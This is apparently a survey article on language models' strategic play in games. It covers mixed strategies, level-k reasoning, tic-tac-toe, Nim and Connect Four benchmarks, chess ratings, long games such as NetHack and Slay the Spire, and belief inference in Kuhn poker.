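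Qwen3.5-9B had four attempts at each of 50 games per size, and the best attempt counted. It succeeded on 34% of 2 × 2 games, 18% of 3 × 3 games and 2% of 5 × 5 games. A simple rule that gives each player the single action with the best worst case succeeded on 72%, 74% and 28%. About two-thirds of random 2 × 2 zero-sum games contain a dominant action, so the model must have failed on at least about half of the games that dominance alone would solve.

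Nie and colleagues call the untrained model's behaviour semantic lookup, meaning that it recognises a familiar game and recalls the answer. The model solved every textbook game but 34% of anonymous 2 × 2 games, and adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered the latter figure to 10%.

The researchers call the next regime learned approximate computation. After training on solved 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 games, the model succeeded on 61% of 5 × 5 games, or 33% counting only its first attempt. The quality of its answers barely changed when the researchers reordered the actions or rescaled the payoffs, so it had learned more than a list of positions.

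The last regime, output-interface failure, begins at around 12 × 12. Nie and colleagues investigated it by hiding 3 × 3 games inside 12 × 12 tables, adding actions that a player could rule out through dominance. The trained model solved 95% of these games, but only 6% when the added actions were random and 1% of ordinary 12 × 12 games. It had evidently learned to discard dominated actions, and the size of the table alone did not make it fail. Some models failed to produce a valid list of probabilities, which is the problem the regime's name suggests, but the calculation was failing too. Models trained to write down their working gave valid replies 93% of the time at 12 × 12 but solved only 4% of the games.

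Nie and colleagues conclude that good results on named games mostly reflect recall. This is convincing for a 9-billion-parameter model that has to answer in a strict format with no working, but much less so for reasoning models. In their tests, Qwen3-32B gave a valid reply only 8% of the time and solved none of the 2 × 2 games. The same model scored 99% on the numerical games in TMGBench, where it could reason first. TMGBench is easier because it never asks for probabilities, but its games are also unnamed tables of ranks, so the model had no names to help it recall the answers.

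### Choosing at random

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. In Vidler and Walsh's single-round games, GPT-4o mini played rock 77% of the time, averaged over seven prompts, so an opponent who always played paper would have won about three rounds in four. Adding the word "randomly" to one prompt raised the share of rock from 75% to 90%. When the prompt explained that the best strategy was to randomise, the share was still 87%.

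In one 1,000-round match, 80% of the rounds were ties, which can be explained simply by how often the two copies played rock. Over the match they played rock 87% of the time, paper 12% and scissors 1%. Two players choosing independently with those probabilities would tie in 0.87² + 0.12² + 0.01² = 77% of rounds. Vidler and Walsh suggest that the model may have been trying to avoid losses, but the prompt gave no points for either a tie or a loss, so a player gained nothing by tying instead of losing.

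Other researchers found that models could often describe the correct strategy but didn't follow it. Guo, Lv and colleagues report this in *The Illusion of Randomness* for rock-paper-scissors, where the correct strategy is to play each move one-third of the time. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports it for an uneven version of matching pennies.

The newest test, *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), includes reasoning models from 2026. It uses the game below, which is not zero-sum. Each cell gives Row's prize and then Column's, as multiples of a base prize.

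| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: top | $k$, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row: bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Row wants to match and Column wants to avoid a match. Column's payoffs don't depend on $k$, so Row always has to play top half the time to keep Column indifferent. Column keeps Row indifferent by playing left with probability $1/k$. A player who is simply drawn to the larger payoff will instead play top more often as $k$ grows.

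All six models did that when they reasoned before choosing. At $k = 8$ they played top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% that an earlier experiment found in people. In many replies, the model worked out the equilibrium first. Foster read a random sample, and in all 16 replies from Gemma 4 31B and all 12 from Qwen3.8 27B, the model calculated the right mix and then argued for a single action. In one, it noted that the equilibrium required a coin toss and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

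An average can hide this behaviour. At $k = 2$, where both actions should be equally likely, the models played each about half the time on average. But Gemma 4, as Row, chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies, and its average came out even only because Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts.

Foster then removed the opponent and the prizes, and told each model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one 6 times in 960, when it should have done so about 166 times. Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points. Perhaps reasoning leads to the more likely letter every time, so random variation in its wording no longer changes the answer.

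When the models were shown their earlier choices, they were predictable in a different way. In all 48 sequences of ten decisions with even odds, Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times. Fair coin tosses would split evenly in about 12 of the 48. Five of the six models switched letters between 80% and 99% of the time, so an opponent could usually have guessed the next choice from the last one.

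As in heads and tails, choosing a single action in a one-off game does not lower a player's expected payoff against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix. It is risky for a language model because many people use the same model, and an opponent who has met one copy can predict the others. At $k = 8$, a Column player who expects Row to play top can play right and earn 2 instead of the equilibrium 1.5, which reduces Row's earnings from 1.875 to 1.

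A random-number tool fixed the problem of carrying out a stated mix. All six models used it almost every time, and their average errors fell to between 1 and 3 points, about what random draws would give in samples of that size. In the game, the models had to decide whether to use the tool. Haiku used it for nearly every decision, but Gemma 4 used it for only 7% of decisions at $k = 4$ and $k = 8$. Foster estimated what an opponent could gain by studying half of a model's replies, picking the best fixed response and playing it against the other half. Even with the tool available, the opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than at equilibrium against four of the models. Its gains against Haiku and Luna were indistinguishable from zero.

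### Predicting the other player

A player following an equilibrium strategy plays the same way against any opponent. Level-k theory describes players by how many steps of "I think that you think" reasoning they take. A level-0 player doesn't consider the opponent, a level-1 player plays the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player plays the best response to a level-1 player, and so on.

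Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that many games cannot reveal a player's level of reasoning. In a simple bargaining game, for example, the best response to a claim is to take whatever remains, so a level 2 player makes the same claim as a level 0 player. They built four games in which each level up to 9 or 10 leads to a different choice. In one, each player names a number from 50 to 70 and receives that amount, plus 24 if it is exactly two below the opponent's number or 8 if it is exactly one below. A level 0 player names 70, a level 1 player 68, a level 2 player 66, and a level 10 player 50.

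When the prompt described the opponent's level, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro made exactly the right choice in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54% of trials, but its choice was within one level of the right one at least 91% of the time. It worked out each best response correctly but tended to stop one step early. Ten levels is far more than the roughly four that earlier experiments with people were designed to detect.

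Zhang and Sarkar then replaced the description with a record of 30 past choices. With the least noisy records, accuracy stayed at 80–91% in the number game but fell to 55–66% in a five-player version, 10–18% in an auction and under 3% in a game of dividing 20 points. They concluded that the models failed to infer the opponent's level. However, the scoring penalises some sensible replies, because it counts a reply as correct only if it responds to the opponent's intended choice, while the records also contain random departures from that choice.

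In the number game, a level-9 opponent intends to name 52, so the study counts 50 as the correct answer. But by the study's own formula, the opponent names 52 only about 76% of the time. If it continues at that rate, naming 50 earns about 50 + 0.76 × 24 = 68 on average, while naming 70 always earns 70. The models named 70 in 64 of 80 such trials, which the study scored as errors.

The same problem is worse in the division game. If the two claims add up to more than 20, the player with the smaller claim gets 80% of it and the other player gets nothing. A level-2 opponent intends to claim 18 but does so only about 43% of the time. Otherwise, it usually claims less. The expected answer of 17 would earn about 5.8 on average against this opponent, while claiming 14 would earn about 10. The very low accuracy in this game is therefore weak evidence that models can't learn from an opponent's record.

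Models were more accurate when their reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected them to do. For example, DeepSeek was right in 21% of those trials and 10% of the rest. Zhang and Sarkar did not control when models reasoned this way, so the difference may be partly because those trials were easier.

Older models could also predict an opponent's move and then fail to use the prediction. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models played two-by-two games for ten rounds. The models saw the history and replied with a single letter. GPT-4 did best overall, earning 85% of the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. It earned 99% in games where both players prefer the same outcome, and 80% in games where the players gain by matching but prefer different matches.

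One such game is the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both choose football, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Ballet reverses these payoffs, and a mismatch gives both nothing. People often solve the repeated game by taking turns. When Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the options, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time. This earns 50 points over ten rounds, whereas matching the program's choices would earn 85.

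GPT-4 had recognised the pattern. When asked to predict the program's next move, it was correct from the fifth round onwards, or from the third when it watched the same game as an observer. When the researchers made it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought, it began alternating from round five. In an experiment with 195 people, this prompt also led players to match choices more often in the Battle of the Sexes and raised the human players' scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it slightly increased joint cooperation but did not change the human players' scores.

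GPT-4's play in the Prisoner's Dilemma looked just as inflexible, but it was a better decision. After a partner defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points and cooperating earned 8, so GPT-4 was maximising its own score. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

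By 2026, researchers had evidence that models can act on what they learn about an opponent. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programmed opponents, each following a pattern that an attentive player could exploit. The strongest models won more often than the 411 people who had faced the same opponents in an earlier study, and could beat more complex patterns. The researchers also searched for short computer programs that reproduced the players' choices. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed model of the opponent than the best one for people. The higher win rates are stronger evidence, because a program can predict a language model's choices well without working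 the way the language model does.

### When leaving equilibrium pays

It was reasonable to depart from equilibrium against the rock-paper-scissors programs, because a player could exploit their patterns. A win paid 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play, the equilibrium strategy, earned an average of 2/3 of a point per round against any opponent. Some of the programs followed their pattern 90% of the time, and a player who had learned the pattern could earn an average of at least 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.6 points per round against them. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) reports that strong models stopped randomising against weaker opponents, whose habits they could exploit.

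The same reasoning applies to Foster's game. At $k = 8$, GPT-6 Luna played left 23% of the time as Column, although the equilibrium rate is 12.5%. Against that opponent, top earns Row 8 × 0.23 + 0.77 ≈ 2.6 and bottom earns about 1.8, so Row's best response is always to play top. The equilibrium mix, which is even between top and bottom, would earn about 2.2. But Luna had no opponent to study in this experiment. Its preference for top as Row would have raised its payoff against a copy of itself and lowered it against a Column who anticipated that preference.

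When the players' interests partly coincide, they can both do better by leaving equilibrium. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested this with 13 models in one-round games with between two and ten actions. Two copies of a model played each other without communicating. The prompt told each copy that its counterpart was the same model and that it should maximise its own reward. If $a$ is their joint payoff, $N$ the joint payoff at the worst symmetric equilibrium, and $O$ and $W$ the best and worst joint payoffs in the table, the score is

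$$s = \begin{cases} (a-N)/(O-N) & \text{if } a \ge N,\\ (a-N)/(N-W) & \text{if } a < N. \end{cases}$$

Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged between 0.77 and 1.00 at every table size and reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna also scored well above 0, but it scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and the Battle of the Sexes. Most of the 11 smaller open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

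A positive score is easier to get than the title of the paper suggests. In one of its examples, a version of the Battle of the Sexes, both copies choose the same option and earn 3 and 2, compared with 1.2 each at the mixed equilibrium. That gives a perfect score of 1, but matching is also a Nash equilibrium, so the players have only beaten the worst equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, random choices beat the Nash equilibrium. With rewards of three minus the years served, as before, the two players' rewards total 4 if both stay silent, 2 if both testify and 3 if only one testifies. Two players who choose by coin toss average a total of 3, which gives a score of 0.5. The open models' scores in this game are therefore no evidence that they reasoned about their counterparts.

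The argument for cooperating with a copy is called superrationality. Suppose a player believes there is a probability $r$ that its copy will make the same choice. Staying silent then earns $2r$ on average and testifying earns $r + 3(1-r)$, so silence is better when $r$ is above 3/4. The usual objection is that the copies choose separately, so testifying earns 1 more whatever the other one does. The two sides disagree about whether a player should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. Silence is clearly better for someone who runs both copies and wants the highest total. Against a stranger, a model that habitually stays silent is easy to exploit, but Sinishaw and colleagues did not test that case.

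Thinking alike is a disadvantage when players need to choose different actions. In these games, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5, far worse than if they had randomised. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute this to copies of the same model following the same reasoning to the same action, with nothing to break the tie. The two larger hosted models did much better, possibly because they used the labels "Player 1" and "Player 2" to take different roles, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

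## Visible sequential games: looking ahead

When players move in turn and nothing is hidden, nobody needs to randomise. Every position has at least one best move, which a player can find by working out what would follow each option. A language model normally has to do this in its own written reasoning, without a search program. In a 2026 test of simple board games, the strongest models played the smallest games almost perfectly but lost at Connect Four to a moderately strong search program.

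### What looking ahead involves

A player has to know where the pieces are and which moves are legal. It then has to see what each side threatens, follow the likely replies, and judge the positions where its calculation stops. An early error affects every later step. For example, a model that has misplaced one disc may calculate correctly, but from the wrong position.

Connect Four players must foresee threats as well as notice those already on the board. Suppose one player has discs at the bottom of columns 3 and 4, and the bottom squares of columns 2, 5 and 6 are empty. That player can't win next turn, but a third disc in column 5 would create two ways to complete a line of four, at column 2 and at column 6, and the opponent could block only one. So the opponent has to act now, but to know that, it must foresee the third disc, its own useless block and the fourth disc.

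Nim is easier because a formula replaces this kind of search. Piles of 2, 3 and 5 can be split into 4s, 2s and 1s, giving 2, 2 + 1, and 4 + 1. The two 2s cancel and the two 1s cancel, so the nim-sum is the remaining 4. The winning move takes four matches from the pile of five and leaves 2, 3 and 1, where everything cancels. Any move the opponent then makes changes one pile and breaks the balance, and the player can always restore it.

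GTBench and PlyBench use the version in which whoever takes the last match loses, so the strategy needs an exception near the end of the game. Suppose the opponent now takes the whole pile of three, leaving 2 and 1. Cutting the 2 down to 1 would restore the balance, but the opponent would take one match and the player would have to take the last. The player should take both matches from the larger pile instead. In general, a player about to leave only piles of one should leave an odd number of them.

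### Small games and Connect Four

In 2026, Rada and Lisý ran PlyBench on nine models, using high reasoning effort where the provider offered it. Each model played 100 games of tic-tac-toe and 100 of Nim against a minimax program that never makes a mistake. With correct play, tic-tac-toe ends in a draw and the second player wins Nim, so a model could win only the 50 Nim games in which it moved second.

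| Model | Optimal tic-tac-toe moves (95% interval) | Tic-tac-toe games lost or forfeited, of 100 | Nim games won, of 50 winnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% (82.8–91.8) | 24 | 44 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% (85.3–93.5) | 20 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% (91.8–97.7) | 9 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% (87.8–95.2) | 16 | 49 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% (90.9–97.2) | 10 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% (97.4–99.9) | 1 | 50 |
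| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% (92.0–97.7) | 9 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% (95.2–99.3) | 4 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% (98.3–100) | 0 | 50 |

The tic-tac-toe percentages make the weaker models look better than they are. The widths of the intervals imply that only about two positions per game count towards the score, because the rest offer no real choice. Against a perfect opponent, one mistake in those positions loses the game. With a score of 94.9%, Qwen 3.5 therefore loses ten games in a hundred that it could have drawn.

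Rada and Lisý place the last three models in the table in the frontier tier and describe their tic-tac-toe play as near-optimal. That description fits GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GLM-5.2 lost as many games as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which is in the lowest tier.

Almost all the models did better at Nim. GPT-5 nano had the lowest rate of optimal moves, at 95.5% (90.4–97.9), followed by GPT-OSS at 98.0% (94.3–99.3) and GPT-5 mini at 99.3% (95.9–99.9). Rada and Lisý suggest that models apply a known formula more easily than they reason about threats on a board.

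A model that does well against a perfect opponent can still play badly against a weak one. GPT-5 mini lost 12 of 100 Nim games to the player that moves at random, so it probably went wrong in positions that rarely came up against minimax. In tic-tac-toe, GPT-OSS forfeited 8 games against minimax by giving an illegal or unreadable move, and 23 against the weaker MCTS program. Rada and Lisý think that MCTS's occasional errors led to unusual positions, which the model had seen less often in training.

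Only the three frontier models were tested on Connect Four. Each played ten games against the random player and ten against MCTS with 5,000 simulations per move. The models won every game against the random player and none against MCTS, so the 95% interval for each model's win rate against MCTS is 0 to 28%.

They also lost quickly. GPT-5.4 placed an average of 10.9 discs per game (6.9–14.9), Gemini 3.1 Pro 13.9 (11.0–16.8) and GLM-5.2 6.2 (3.7–8.7). If both sides play perfectly, the first player wins with the 41st disc of the game, after the loser has placed 20. Such short losses suggest that the models overlooked traps only a few moves deep, like the one in columns 2 to 6.

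Ten games are enough to show that these models were weaker than the search program, but not by how much. The results also don't show which step failed, since a model that loses track of the discs and one that tracks them but doesn't look ahead would both lose early. The 2024 models in GTBench also lost every time to MCTS, which ran only a fifth as many simulations there. PlyBench does not include the newer GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 models.

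Longer reasoning did help in tic-tac-toe. Between the low and high effort settings, GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves rose from 73.1% to 88.0%, and GPT-5 mini's from 75.8% to 92.2%. GPT-5 nano wrote about seven times as much per move at the high setting as at the low one, and GPT-5 mini about five times as much.

### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

Tic-tac-toe and Nim are so well known that a model might play them from memory, and its mistakes might come from faulty recall. To test this, Rada and Lisý rewrote the rules while keeping every position and move equivalent. The mildest rewrite of tic-tac-toe leaves out the name and replaces X and O with B and W.

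In the magic square version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the eight sets of three that add up to 15 are exactly the eight lines of a grid with rows 2, 7, 6; 9, 5, 1; and 4, 3, 8. A player holding 2 and 7, for example, threatens to complete the top row with 6. The "plus five" version raises every number by 5 and the target to 30. The last version is a story in which each player tries to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps, and no two jumps in the game may have the same length.

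The table shows the percentage of optimal moves in each version. The figures in brackets are the percentages of reasoning summaries that named tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Original | Magic square | Plus five | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 88.8 (93) | 78.5 (42) | 84.4 (48) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 90.1 (95) | 77.9 (54) | 83.5 (74) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 (92) | 99.1 (26) | 70.3 (19) |
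| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 96.7 (59) | 97.1 (58) | 95.3 (86) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 100 (100) | 98.6 (63) | 72.1 (44) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 (83) | 99.5 (41) | 100 (76) |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 100 (91) | 93.7 (28) | 95.9 (76) |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 100 (58) | 99.5 (44) | 99.1 (71) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 (99) | 100 (83) | 100 (98) |

Most of the models played no worse when the game was disguised, though all of them should have if they had relied on stored positions of Xs and Os. Rada and Lisý conclude that the errors come mainly from reasoning during the game, not from faulty recall. Their best example is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its plus-five summaries but still chose an optimal move 99.1% of the time.

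Four models even did better in the plus-five version than in the original. Rada and Lisý attribute the good scores on the plain magic square to its fame as a puzzle, but that doesn't explain the plus-five scores. Perhaps checking whether three numbers add up to 30 is easier in text than spotting a line on a grid.

Results on the river story fit their conclusion less well. Flash Lite's rate fell to 70.3% (63.5–76.3) and Qwen 3.5's to 72.1% (65.6–77.9), far below their original scores. These two models also named tic-tac-toe least often in the story, while Gemini 3.1 Pro named it most often and played perfectly. Recognising the game may have let the stronger models use memorised information about it. Alternatively, a model that misinterpreted the story may have failed both to name the game and to play it.

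A good score on a disguised game doesn't rule out recall, because a model that works out it is playing tic-tac-toe can draw on anything it remembers about the game. A model may also recognise the game without naming it. GPT-5.4 named tic-tac-toe in only 49% of summaries for the mildest version, which changed only the letters. A more informative test would compare the same model's moves when it recognises the game and when it doesn't.

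Translating a disguised game also takes more reasoning. GPT-5.4 wrote about 800 tokens per move in the original game and 3,600 in the river story, so its steady score depended on having enough tokens to reason.

The Nim disguises gave similar results. In one, players add matches until each pile reaches a target size, and whoever completes the last pile loses. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 named Nim in only 76% and 71% of their summaries but still chose optimal moves at least 99% of the time. GPT-OSS's rate of optimal moves fell from 98.0% to 91.7%.

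### Unfamiliar games

Another way to limit recall is to invent a game. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) introduced TCG-Bench, a two-player card game in the style of Magic: The Gathering. Each player starts with 10 life points and plays cards to reduce the other's to zero. The software is public, but the 30 cards used for testing are private, so no strategy guide for them can have entered a model's training data. The model receives the rules and card descriptions before it plays. The players' hands are hidden, so the game isn't fully visible, but it requires planning over about 12 turns, with three or four legal moves in each.

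For each legal move, the opponent simulates a set number of games with random play, then picks the move that wins most often. The 17 models won an average of 35.8% of games when the opponent ran one simulation per legal move, 13.1% when it ran five, and 2.5% when it ran 1,000. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3-235B, all from 2025.

Alrashed and colleagues may be too harsh in describing the models as worse than random players. For their main results, they replaced any reply that broke the required format with a random legal move. When they read replies more leniently, and so used more of the moves the models had intended, win rates rose considerably. The intended moves must therefore have been better than the random replacements, at least for the models in that comparison.

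To test how much prior exposure matters, they trained SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, on 2,000 examples from expert games mixed with 8,000 ordinary examples. Its win rate against the five-simulation opponent rose from 16% to 30%. They reasonably take this as a warning about game benchmarks whose strategies are available online. But people also improve by studying expert games, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model memorised moves or came to understand the game better.

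It is also hard to attribute the low scores in general to unfamiliarity, because TCG-Bench differs from tic-tac-toe in size, hidden hands and luck, and the study includes no equally difficult familiar game for comparison.

Later models have done much better in new environments without opponents. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzles in which the player must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, available by September 2026, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote the rules it had inferred in its own compact notation, which it used to track the state and plan its moves.

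The research group Epoch AI uses Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game, to test whether models learn from practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs were Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, the newest of which is from November 2026. A model that can do this needs less prior knowledge of a game, but most one-off decisions don't allow ten attempts.

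### Chess

Chess combines all the steps of looking ahead in one much larger game. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested some of these steps separately and also ran more than 800 full games with 13 models. The paper appeared at the ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in July 2026, but its models are from 2025.

To test board reading, Liu and colleagues asked models which piece stood on a given square and where it could legally move. OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking answered almost perfectly. Yet no model beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players and has a rating of about 1600 on the chess site Lichess, roughly the average there. This suggests that the best reasoning models' main weakness was choosing moves rather than reading the board.

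Most weaker models could not play effectively without a list of legal moves, and a few did worse than a random player, mainly because they forfeited games with illegal or unreadable replies. Nearly all the models played badly in "bullet" mode, which forbids reasoning before the move. But o3, Doubao, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still played competently in "blindfold" mode, where a model sees only the moves so far and must reconstruct the board.

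Notation can distort chess results too. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts a move written in invalid notation as illegal, even if the move itself would be legal. Such replies made up 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers and 0.07% of GPT-5's with moderate reasoning.

Published ratings show rapid progress, but they use different scales. In August 2025, Kaggle's Game Arena ran a tournament in which models played from text alone, with no tools. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and the runner-up, Grok 4, 1395. Four months later, *LLM CHESS* (2025) put o3 at about 758, based on games at low reasoning effort against a chess engine set to graded skill levels. The reasoning setting, harness and reference opponents were all different, so the gap of about 900 points doesn't show that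 o3 got weaker, and a chess rating means little without those details.

*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reported that by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Kaggle ratings, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models. In October 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730. None of ChessArena's models could beat a player rated 1600. If the scales match, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 94% against such a player and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 97%. Against the median grandmaster, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 5%.

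The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed to win any of its ten Connect Four games. One explanation is that people have written far more about chess, so a model can rely on familiar patterns instead of calculating. The Connect Four program may also have been a harder opponent than you would expect from its moderate number of simulations, and the two tests used different prompts. Even so, the comparison shows that a high chess rating is poor evidence of how well a model looks ahead in another game.

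Bhaskar and colleagues also built a chess model called QUEEN, with about 4 billion parameters, that reached a rating of 2697. It connects a small general language model to Leela, a neural network that plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching. The researchers first trained the connection with questions about the position, including what the board would look like after up to eight more moves. In each later round of training, QUEEN explained a position, analysed the positions after its most promising moves, and combined the results into a better explanation, which the researchers then trained it to produce directly.

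Seven rounds of training raised QUEEN's rating from 1782 to 2697. Training can therefore give a model some of the benefit of looking ahead, so that it needs less search when it plays. But QUEEN had an expert chess network from the start, which a language model lacks when it faces an unfamiliar game.

### Long games

Small errors matter more in a long game. If a game requires 100 sound decisions and any blunder loses it, a player who is right 99% of the time wins only 37% of games. Most long games allow some blunders, but they also require a player to remember its plans and manage resources it won't need until much later.

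*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously long dungeon-exploration game, on 21 September 2026, at its third attempt and after 37,140 turns. To Kenny's knowledge, no LLM had done this before. The model had written its own harness, with files for memory and helper programs for tedious tasks, and it could consult the game's source code. The win shows that the model can succeed with this software, but three attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often it would.

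Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark tests models more systematically on Slay the Spire, a single-player video game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of monsters. The model plays by clicking on the screen and has to continue for long stretches without help. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that leading models had gone from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty in six months. GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the highest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, Astra won 17%, and the other models won almost none, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

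Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, so the models may have learned strategies for it in training. The researchers therefore also tested them on its sequel, released in 2026. The sequel's highest difficulty is easier than the original's. Top humans win about 95% of runs at that level, and Astra won 35%. Astra won about a fifth as often as the best humans in the original and over a third as often in the sequel. If it had relied mainly on remembered strategies, the gap should have been wider in the sequel.

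A specialised program can still do far better. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes an engine that won 90 of 100 runs with one of the game's characters at the highest difficulty. The engine learned by playing about 13.8 million games over a month on a desktop computer. During the test, it examined up to 262,000 positions before each move.

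## Hidden information: from observation to belief to action

In tic-tac-toe or Connect Four, a player who calculates far enough will find a best move. When part of the game is hidden, the player also has to infer what it can't see from the opponent's behaviour, choose an action that makes sense given that inference, and avoid revealing its own hidden information through its actions. Match results are a poor measure of these skills, because a player with a bad belief can win by luck. Several 2026 studies therefore asked models what they believed, or estimated their beliefs from the numbers inside the network, and compared the result with the model's move.

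### A Queen facing a bet

Kuhn poker, the three-card game in GTBench, is small enough to work through by hand. Each player puts in one chip to start, and a bet or call adds one more. Suppose the first player always bets with the King, bets a third of the time with the Jack, and never bets with the Queen. The second player holds the Queen and sees a bet.

Before the bet, the first player was equally likely to hold the King or the Jack. In six such hands, three Kings produce three bets and three Jacks produce one, so three bets in four come from a King. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

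$$P(\text{King}\mid\text{bet}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13} = \frac34.$$

With that belief, calling wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two otherwise, for an average of 2 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = −1. Folding loses the chip already in the pot, so its payoff is also −1. In general, if the probability of a King is $p$, calling earns $2 - 4p$ on average, so the player should call when $p$ is below 3/4 and fold when it is above.

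A player holding the Queen who ignored the bet would keep $p$ at 1/2, value a call at 0, and call every time. Against this opponent the mistake doesn't lower the player's expected winnings, because calling and folding are equally good. But an opponent who noticed the habit could stop bluffing and win two chips from the player with every King.

The first player needs to bet in a way that doesn't reveal its card. If it bet only with Kings, the second player would fold every Queen and the King would never win more than one chip. If it bluffed with every Jack, the second player would call with every Queen, and each bluff would lose two chips. Betting every King and one Jack in three avoids both problems. The first player can also bet its Kings less often, as long as it bets them at three times the rate of its Jacks.

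In equilibrium, the second player calls with a Queen one time in three, which works in a similar way. A first player who bluffs with a Jack then loses two chips to a King and breaks even on average against a Queen. The average result is −1, the same as passing with the Jack. Every equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker involves some randomising like this.

### Asking for the belief and the action separately

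Kingston and colleagues tested three small open models from 2024: Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo. The models played Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, one-die Liar's Dice, the bidding game Goofspiel, and a 2 × 2 version of Dark Hex, in which players can't see where their opponent places stones. Each model faced four opponents: a program that always bets, one that had learned by playing itself, one that follows the CFR+ equilibrium strategy, and one that computes its own beliefs and responds to them. The main runs covered 1,000 hands on each of ten random seeds for every combination of model, game and opponent, or about 1.2 million model decisions in total.

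At every decision, the software first asked the model for an action. A second prompt described the same situation and asked for the probabilities of what was hidden, such as the opponent's card. This prompt didn't mention the action, so the model couldn't adjust its stated belief to justify it.

The first score is belief error. It compares the stated belief with the equilibrium posterior, which is the belief that Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays the CFR+ strategy. The measure is the total variation distance,

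$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \frac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|,$$

which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If the Queen's holder gives even odds when the right answer is 3/4 and 1/4, the distance is half of 1/4 + 1/4, or 0.25.

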